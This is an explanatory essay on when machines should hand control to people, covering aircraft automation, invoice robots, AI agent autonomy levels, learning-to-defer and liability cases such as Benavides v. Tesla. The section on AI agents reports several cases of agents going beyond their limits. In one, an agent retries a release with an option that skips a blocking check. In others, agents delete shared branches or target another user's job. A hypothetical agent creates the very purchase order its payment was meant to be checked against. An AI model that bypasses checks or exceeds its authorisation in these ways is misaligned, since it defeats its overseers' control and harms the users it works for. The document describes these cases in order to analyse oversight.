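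Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). Early reports suggested that the crew were incapacitated, but the operator said that both pilots remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, 2025).

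The landing therefore showed that the system can work in a real emergency, but it did not rescue an unconscious crew. It was still reasonable for the system to take over when it did, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often before the person notices, and a pilot's assurance that everything is fine is therefore poor evidence. Cabin pressure is also easy to measure, and a false alarm does little harm if a healthy pilot can switch the system off.

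A fighter pilot may have much less time. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it out of the dive. According to Fighter Sweep, older equipment only warned the pilot and often gave false alarms. A warning does not help a pilot who has fainted during a hard turn, or who is disoriented and believes the aircraft is climbing.

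In 2016 an Arizona Air National Guard pilot lost consciousness this way, and the system recovered his F-16 from its dive. According to Asia Times, he then came round and took the controls without realising what had happened. He had been completely out of the loop, but the aircraft was no longer diving when he took over.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. Flying into the ground, which the system is designed to prevent, had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

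Pilots would probably have rejected a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. Air Combat Command's design rule is that Auto GCAS should activate only when a collision would otherwise occur, and the pilot can override it. Unlike MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while capable pilots fought it, Auto GCAS makes one brief correction, then returns control. That correction is nearly always right if the ground really is as close as the system calculates.

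### Airliners with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using cockpit automation to reduce airline crews. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on both, including experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024.

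The study, published in June 2025, found insufficient evidence that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits, AIN (2025) reported. EASA paused its work on new rules. In FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping their jobs, called the finding clear. The finding means that manufacturers have not met the burden of proving equal safety, not that one pilot has been proven more dangerous. It is sensible to place that burden on manufacturers because two-pilot crews already have a very good safety record.

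A system like Autoland could take over if a lone pilot collapsed, though certifying one for a large airliner would be a separate task. It would not replace the second pilot's ordinary work of sharing the load and catching mistakes. A sleeping colleague is not an immediate substitute either, as the captain's return to the cockpit of Air France 447 showed. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA will not reconsider single-pilot operations until cockpits have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, as well as automatic backups for when the pilot cannot act.

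## Software processes and AI agents

Many companies already use software that does office work without a human operator. Such a program, which the software industry calls an unattended robot, may process invoices overnight and leave a clerk a list of the ones it could not finish. It is easier to build than a driverless car, partly because an unfinished invoice can wait until morning, while a stopped car may block the road.

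### Attended and unattended robots

In robotic process automation, a software robot operates other programs through their screens, reading fields, clicking buttons and typing as an employee would. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, studied the websites of 18 vendors, all of which sold both attended and unattended robots. An attended robot works when a user starts it, often on that user's computer, while an unattended robot needs no user and usually runs on a server.

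Attended and unattended robots need different permissions. UiPath, a leading vendor, gives the example of expense reports. An attended robot fills in an employee's report and submits it with the employee's own password. It must not have wider access, because an employee who paused it just after it had logged in to the approval system could approve a report for any amount. An unattended robot can safely have this access because nobody is sitting in front of it. It might approve every report under a set sum, using credentials that an administrator has configured.

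UiPath's *About triggers* lists four ways to start an unattended robot: at a set time, when a new item enters a queue, when a specified event occurs, or through a call from another program.

Suppose a firm receives an electronic invoice for £480 from its stationery supplier. The invoice's arrival adds an item to a queue. A software robot copies the details into the accounting program and looks for a purchase order for the same amount. If it finds one, and the amount is under £500, it schedules the payment. The robot's designers set this scope and listed the exceptions it tests for.

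The response to a failed case depends on why it failed. UiPath calls a technical failure, such as an accounting program freezing, an application exception. The robot can try again, since the program may have recovered. A business exception comes from missing or incomplete data, such as an invoice without an order number. Trying again would not help, so by default the system doesn't, and the designer can have it notify a person. The distinction is similar to the one between a restart and a lock-out on older steam boilers.

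If a person has to supply something, such as an order number, the workflow suspends itself and adds a task to a shared list. Once someone in the accounts department enters the number, UiPath's system resumes the job on any available robot. The handover doesn't have to happen within seconds, but it does depend on someone checking the list. About 80% of the vendors that Vu and colleagues studied offered tools for managers to approve or reject requests, but only about 30% offered a way to escalate a neglected task, for example to a more senior manager.

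The robot cannot catch a mistake that its designers did not think of. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers, and the order is still open, the robot pays both. Designers often build robots by recording an employee at work. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025) warns that a recording of a case that goes well may leave out the exceptional ones.

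### Adding learned components

A scripted software robot needs its data in fixed places, but suppliers send scans, photographs and emails. Companies therefore add machine-learning software that recognises text, sorts messages by subject or extracts their meaning. Laakmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of projects combining software robots with AI use the AI to process documents.

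The £480 invoice can now arrive as a crooked photograph in an unfamiliar layout. The software returns an amount and a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold chosen by the designers, perhaps 90%, the robot suspends the job until a person has checked the reading. A reply in the UiPath forum thread *Action Center Validation* points out that other invoices don't have to wait if each one is a separate job.

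The designers still decide what the robot may pay, but they can no longer list every document it can read. The confidence score catches some exceptions but misses errors that receive a high score. If a smudge makes the software read £4,800 as £480 with a score of 98%, the reading passes both the confidence check and the £500 limit. The old matching rule catches the error because the purchase order shows £4,800. A firm that dropped this rule because its software had become more accurate would lose its best protection against the remaining mistakes.

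### Giving an agent a goal

An AI agent can also choose the steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions in an environment, such as clicking a button or searching the web. Many use a large language model, so people can instruct them in ordinary sentences.

A finance manager might tell an agent to pay the month's invoices and sort out any that don't match a purchase order. A script would stop at a £480 invoice for paper that had no purchase order. The agent might instead search the company's email, find that a colleague ordered the paper by telephone, create the missing order and pay the supplier. This could save a clerk half an hour, but the agent would have created the record that the payment was supposed to be checked against.

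*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) describes an automated system as one in which designers define every possible decision in advance. An unforeseen situation may therefore force the system to halt or wait for a person. In an autonomous system, agents manage the process themselves, and people may intervene only to prevent undesired consequences. An automated system's lack of alternatives is a crude safeguard, because the system often has to stop when something is wrong. An agent usually has something else to try, so it has to recognise when it should stop.

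| Stage | Who sets the scope? | Who recognises exceptions? | What happens to an unforeseen case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The designers, through rules | The designers, in advance | The robot stops, or processes it as normal |
| Script with learned reader | The designers, though the reader's training limits what it can read | The confidence score and the designers' rules | It goes to a person if the score is low or a rule fails |
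| Agent | The manager, in ordinary language, within permissions that an administrator sets | The agent, or a person who is watching | The agent tries another way, or asks |

### Levels for processes and agents

In *Six Levels of Autonomous Process Execution Management (APEM)*, van der Aalst (2022) proposed a first attempt at a scale for office processes, inspired by the driving levels. At Level 1 the system detects problems, such as late payments, and may alert staff. At Level 2 it also recommends what to do. At Level 3 it deals with some problems itself while people stay ready to take over. At Level 4 it makes all the decisions in principle but may request help with unexpected behaviour. At Level 5 it also handles unexpected behaviour itself.

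The unattended invoice script is only at Level 0 because van der Aalst bases his levels on who manages the process, which includes noticing that payments are late and changing how the work is done. Railway grades depend on the staff on board, so a comparable train would be at the top of that scale. Van der Aalst's comparison with cars is slightly inaccurate. He writes that a Level 3 driver must be alert and ready to take over at any time, which is closer to the Level 2 driver's role. Staff in his Level 3 process must also be alert and ready to take over.

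Dumas and colleagues replace the single scale with a triangle whose corners represent people, fixed rules and agents. A process's position depends on who carries out its steps and who coordinates them. Adding a learned reader to the invoice script moves it closer to the agents' corner, but it stays in the rules region. If an agent coordinates the work, the process moves into the agents' region, even if the old robot still enters the data. The triangle does not rank agents above scripts, which is an advantage because a script may still be the better choice when designers can list the cases. But it does not show who watches for exceptions.

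Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. Applied to the invoices, they might work like this:

1. As an operator, the user pays the invoices and asks the agent for help, such as finding an order.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the invoices with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions, such as which budget to charge, but may be unable to take over directly.
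4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something important, such as a large payment.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of what the agent has done and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised. The paper suggests that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it without help, then add help until it succeeded often enough.

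That test partly measures capability. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail when working alone, so it would get a low level even though its users would have no chance to correct it. An evaluator would also need to record whether an agent asks for help when it needs it.

TrustX, a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Other scales measure an agent's performance or its own role instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their labels can be confused with Feng's, because the "consultant" on one of them is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng's consultant is the user of an agent that takes the lead.

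A product may operate at more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 agents. It placed ordinary chat at Level 1, but the same product's research mode could be anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5. On business platforms, an employee typically sets up an agent at Level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the agent often works at Levels 3 to 5 and can start without anyone's involvement, for example when a new email arrives.

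Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could act autonomously. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may have controls that the documentation leaves out.

### How people supervise agents

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

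Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this difference as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore does not always mean the user caught a dangerous mistake, and the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes users missed.

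The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. The agent may have some ability to recognise its limits, since it asked more questions when the work was harder. But Anthropic used its own AI to classify the sessions, and acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

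Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users may also have rejected plans just because they preferred another approach.

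To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. During each session, the company replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

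The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check. Still, the result fits the flight-simulator experiments on complacency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* had already named "meaningless rubber stamping" as a problem for Level 4 agents.

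Many users had already turned off some permission requests. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI has introduced a similar check for its programming agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 10,000 actions from internal use. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted its user 720 times. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those actions and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues caution that these ratios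 depend on the task and the settings. The low number of interruptions doesn't show that all 713 approvals were right.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

A person supervising an agent, like one supervising a Level 2 car, is less likely to catch a mistake after a long stretch without trouble. But an agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, while a car on a motorway has to keep moving or find somewhere to stop. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version of their files. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone, but Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions.

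Even at that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would average four irreversible ones. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering. An agent that pays invoices would probably have a higher rate, because the firm may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster. Waiting can also cause harm if a bill is due that day or the agent has only partly updated a database.

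An agent's scope is harder to define than a car's, although some limits are exact. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually work only within the current project's files. The computer can enforce these limits reliably, but an agent that stays within them can still delete the wrong file.

The rest of the scope depends on what the user meant. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). The agent began deleting branches from a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Unlike a car checking its speed against a limit of 60 km/h, an agent has no sensor that can determine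 whether a branch is old enough or which job is the user's.

Automatic checks have the same difficulty. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

The finance manager can set numerical limits for part of the instruction, for example by letting the agent ignore differences of up to £5 and giving it an account that cannot pay more than £500. These limits do not specify whether "sort out" includes creating a purchase order. The agent would have to ask, and the manager would have to read the request before approving it.

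## Choosing the handover point

An agent that handles invoices saves little work if it asks its manager about every odd one, but it will eventually pay a fraudster if it never asks. Designers deciding when a machine should hand over have to compare the mistakes it would make by carrying on with those a person would make by taking over, which depend heavily on how much notice the person gets.

### The expected-loss rule

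The expected loss of a choice is the harm it does on average: the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its cost, all added together. A machine should hand over when its own expected loss exceeds the person's, given the notice they will have, plus the cost of the handover. If a mistake does the same harm *H* whoever makes it, the machine should hand over when

*mH > h(t)H + c*

where *m* is the machine's chance of a mistake, *h(t)* is the person's chance after *t* seconds' notice, and *c* is the cost of the handover, such as a clerk's time or an interrupted film.

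Whether a machine should hand over difficult cases depends partly on how prepared the person is. Suppose that the machine errs in 2% of these cases, a prepared person in 1%, and a person with two seconds' notice in 10%, and that the handover has no other drawbacks. The machine should then hand over to a prepared person, but keep the cases if the person would have only two seconds' notice.

The reversal point depends on how quickly people get ready. The table below uses an invented curve, *h(t) = 1% + 9% × e^(−(t − 2)/3)*, in which the extra errors caused by surprise shrink by about 28% every second.

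| Notice | Person's errors | Better choice if the handover is free | Better choice if it costs 0.5% of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10% | Machine | Machine |
| 5 s | 4.3% | Machine | Machine |
| 8 s | 2.2% | Machine | Machine |
| 10 s | 1.6% | Person | Machine |
| 15 s | 1.1% | Person | Person |

The break-even point is 8.6 seconds for a handover with no penalty and 10.7 seconds for the one with a penalty. If the penalty were more than 1% of *H*, a handover would never be worthwhile, because even a fully prepared person is only one percentage point better than the machine. Designers have little data to draw the real curve, since most takeover experiments time the driver's first action instead of counting mistakes.

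The handover point should therefore depend on the person's readiness as well as the machine's confidence. The machine should hand over to a prepared person whenever its own chance of a mistake exceeds 1%, but if the person would be startled, it should wait until that chance exceeds 10%. A car that always handed over at 5% would keep some cases that a prepared driver would handle better, and would give a startled driver some that the car would handle better.

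The car also has to estimate whether the driver is prepared. If the estimated probability from camera images is *q*, the driver's expected error rate is *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 10%. This is below the machine's 2% only if *q* is above about 89%.

Many machines can also stop. Suppose that pulling over ends badly in 3% of cases. If the car's chance of a mistake rose to 15%, a driver with two seconds' notice would do better than the car, but pulling over would be better still. When pulling over is that safe, a two-second handover is never the best choice. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop, so its designers have to choose between leaving a poorly performing autopilot in control and handing over to a crew that isn't expecting it.

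### Chow's rule

The simplest version of the rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 analysis of when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0, and declining a loss of *c*. If the likeliest answer has probability *p*, the expected loss from giving it is 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore decline when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is less than 1 − *c*.

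*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. It doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because the decision is the same. If *c* were above 0.5, the machine would never decline, since the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

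The same reasoning can set the confidence threshold for invoice-reading software. If a clerk's check costs £2 and a misread invoice costs £20 to correct, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold should be 90%. If a misreading would cost £400, the threshold should be 99.5%. A single threshold for all invoices is therefore too strict for small ones or too lax for large ones. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form of Chow's rule, in which *c* can differ from case to case.

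Chow assumed that the machine's probability estimates are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. This would help if the software consistently overestimates the probability of one class, but not if it misreads a single smudged invoice with 98% confidence.

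### Learning to defer

Chow's machine declines a case when its confidence is low, whether or not a person would do better. For example, a radiologist may also be unable to read a blurred X-ray. In learning to defer, engineers train a system on examples that include both the correct answer and a human expert's answer, so that it learns which cases the expert handles better.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard method. One part of the system answers, and another decides whether to defer to the expert. The training objective counts an error whenever the machine or expert handling the case gets it wrong. The best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right on that case. A machine that is 70% sure should keep a case that the expert would get right only 60% of the time, and one that is 95% sure should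 defer if the expert would be right 99% of the time. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 would do the opposite in both cases.

Small adjustments to a neural network usually leave its number of mistakes unchanged, so that number can't guide training and engineers use a substitute. They add a "defer" output beside the outputs for the possible answers. Training strengthens the output for the correct answer, and also strengthens "defer" whenever the expert got that example right. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that, under ideal conditions, this leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of mistakes directly.

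Most of these systems treat the expert as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and takes account of the expert's recent results.

They tested it on sorting small photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real people over 50 pictures. For a person whose accuracy fell sharply after picture 30, ordinary learning to defer got 90.4% of the pictures right and the new system got 93.7%. The gains for the other two were about two points and one point. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, although with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came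 from accounting for when in a session people tend to get worse. Hiding the expert's results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but the results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

The system can check the expert only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check for recovery.

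Handing over a case can also make the person worse at later ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert who improves during a warm-up and then tires with each case the machine passes on. Its system plans the whole session while keeping the expert's share of cases within a set range, such as 55% to 65%. It was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the expert the same share. But the simulated expert recovers only between sessions, so the system cannot learn when to offer a break.

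Other researchers have extended the method to several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an experiment with three groups of human labellers, altered so that each was reliable on different categories. The system learned to send pictures to the more suitable groups. Training on several experts takes more work because each one has to label the examples. In 2025 DeSalvo and colleagues reduced this work by asking only some of the experts about each example, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

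These methods suit decisions about X-rays and invoices better than driving. The simulated experts perform worse over time or under heavier workloads, but they always have long enough to look at the case. A car's system would have to learn how drivers perform after two, five or ten seconds' notice. That would take thousands of recorded takeovers, including bad ones, and nobody could safely collect those on public roads.

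### Four positions

One way to keep the person's error rate low is to keep them driving. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the system steer together, so the driver already has both hands on the wheel if the system fails. The best argument for this is that people stay aware of a situation by acting in it, as the experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests. Critics reply that it saves the driver no time. They also point out that drivers of Level 2 cars are supposed to stay engaged but often do not, though this objection is weaker because those drivers mostly watch, whereas a driver under shared control has to steer. A better objection is that the machine may improve. If it erred in only 0.5% of difficult cases, giving the final say to a person who errs in 1% could make the car less safe.

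Supporters of Level 3 would let the driver stop watching the road and rely on ample warning before a handover. On the invented curve, a driver with 15 seconds' notice makes little more than half as many mistakes as the machine, and can watch a film until the warning comes. But this works only for limits that the car can foresee, so the manufacturer still has to pay for much of the hardware of a Level 4 car. BMW and Mercedes-Benz could not make that hardware profitable in slow traffic. Supporters can answer that a system usable in more conditions would spread the cost, and that if a person takes over at an exit ramp, the car doesn't have to park there.

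Others would skip the middle levels and have the machine provide its own fallback, as Google decided to do early on. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had let employees use a motorway driving system in about 2013 and had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. Google dropped the system and concentrated on cars that need no driver. A Level 4 car may still need a person's help, but only after it has stopped, when a two-minute delay would cause inconvenience rather than a crash.

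The main reply to the argument for an independent fallback is that stopping can be dangerous, and that people will keep crashing ordinary cars until Level 4 arrives. Supervised systems might prevent some of those crashes. Google's trial also came before the eye-tracking cameras that many such systems now have, so it does not show how people would behave with one. But a camera cannot give a startled driver more time to react, so the argument for an independent fallback does not depend on how Google's employees behaved.

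The fourth position is that control should shift with the person's workload and condition. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to argue that the machine must sometimes take control without being asked. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. A warning prevents the collision only if the car detects the danger, notices that the driver is not braking, and gets the driver to respond in time. If these happen with probabilities of 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning prevents about 75% of such collisions. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response, so it prevents about 94%.

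Automatic braking would activate falsely as often as a warning, but its false activations are more harmful, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Shifting control in both directions is harder, since the machine has to assess the person's condition correctly and the person has to know who is in control. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that rates its expert as unreliable handles more cases itself, which reduces human oversight even if the system is the one that is wrong. They want experts to be able to override it.

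The case for a fallback that doesn't depend on a human is strongest for cars, because a car can usually stop and a sleeping passenger can't quickly become a competent driver. The case is much weaker for airliners, which have to keep flying and already carry trained crews. Keeping those crews engaged matters more than reducing their workload.

### Whether operators may override protection

If a machine can take control to prevent an accident, its designers also have to decide whether the person can take it back. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a moment. Soft protection stiffens the wheel, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, but if the car's assessment of the traffic is wrong, the driver cannot override it.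 Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection, even though the simulated system never made a mistake. They suggest that people accept help with something they failed to do more easily than being stopped from doing what they want.

Engineers who design factories and power stations have the same dispute. In *When to Trust the Operators* (2013), an exchange of letters in the trade magazine *Control*, Harold Wade argued that designers cannot foresee every abnormal situation, so operators must be able to intervene in the unforeseen ones. Béla Lipták agreed about unforeseen events, but asked what should happen if the operator is asleep, foolish or a terrorist. He compared safety automation to an airbag, which responds automatically and cannot be turned off.

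Past incidents support both limiting and preserving an operator's ability to override automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling water that had started automatically, because a misleading reading made them think there was too much water. The reactor core partly melted. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the automatic protection was wrong, and the crew that landed safely did so by switching it off.

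The expected-loss rule can help separate the two kinds of case. Suppose that nine out of ten activations are false alarms, and that operators override 95% of the false ones but also 5% of the real ones. In a chemical plant, a needless shutdown might cost £200,000 and an explosion £100 million. Allowing overrides would then save an average of £171,000 per activation in needless shutdowns but add an average of £500,000 in explosion losses, so the plant should not let operators override the protection. If a false activation were as deadly as the danger itself, as on an aircraft that automatically pushes its nose down, the same operators would prevent 171 disasters for each one they caused. Lipták's airbag is therefore a good model only where a false activation does little harm.

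### How liability moves the point

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability as one of the risks when a model and a person share a decision. Unclear accountability can also affect safety, because the manufacturer chooses the handover point and has a financial reason to count mainly the losses it would have to pay for.

In the earlier example, the machine errs in 2% of difficult cases and a driver with two seconds' notice errs in 10%. Suppose the manufacturer pays the full cost of crashes its system causes, but only a share *s* of the cost of crashes that follow a handover. Handing over then saves it money whenever *s* × 10% is less than 2%, which means whenever *s* is below 20%, even though handing over causes five times as many crashes.

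*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Elish's idea, applies it to the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and the Uber test driver in Tempe. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

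Elish's concept describes a real pattern, but it doesn't specify how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame them. The Uber driver could have seen the road by looking up, whereas the Air France crew had to diagnose a confusing fault at night.

### British and German law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits the driver's responsibility while an authorised feature drives the car. The person in a position to drive is then called the user-in-charge, and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but still has duties such as insuring it. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

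After the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts only until the transition period ends. The user is then responsible for the driving, whether or not they have taken over. The Act requires the feature to allow enough time and to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The length of the period still matters, because if it were ten seconds, a user who needed twelve would be legally responsible for two seconds for a car they did not yet control.

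Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn their attention from the road while an automated system is driving. They must remain alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive as intended. A driver who is lawfully reading is therefore still partly responsible for noticing when the system can't handle a situation. The American terms for Drive Pilot contain a similar condition.

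German law makes it easier to compensate victims than to assign blame. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove whether the driver or the system was in control. The insurer can pursue the manufacturer afterwards, and the car has to record when control passed between driver and system. For vehicles without a driver, a 2021 amendment requires a human "technical supervisor" who can remotely deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre.

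### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts more often divide responsibility after an accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

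The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert. At 62 mph, a car covers 46 metres in that time but needs 64 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The alert therefore came too late for McGee to stop, even if he had been looking at the screen and reacted instantly.

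McGee had a clear view of the junction for about 11 seconds, from at least 1,000 feet away. He accepted that watching the road was his job, and both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla had earlier opportunities to prevent it. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was for motorways and similar roads, yet the car let him use it on this one. He had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

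The court let the jury hear expert evidence that the design was defective because Autopilot worked outside its operational design domain and used force on the steering wheel to measure the driver's attention. Tesla argued that the wheel sensor was irrelevant because it had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs replied that this was the problem, because he had a hand on the wheel but was not looking at the road.

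In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Tesla had argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

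The appeal is pending in the federal Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July 2026, the Chamber, a business lobby, and other groups filed a brief arguing that the law should not require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

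Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway. Tesla reached the confidential settlement shortly before trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had allowed the family to argue that the name "Autopilot" and statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had misled buyers.

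### Whether blame falls on whoever could have acted

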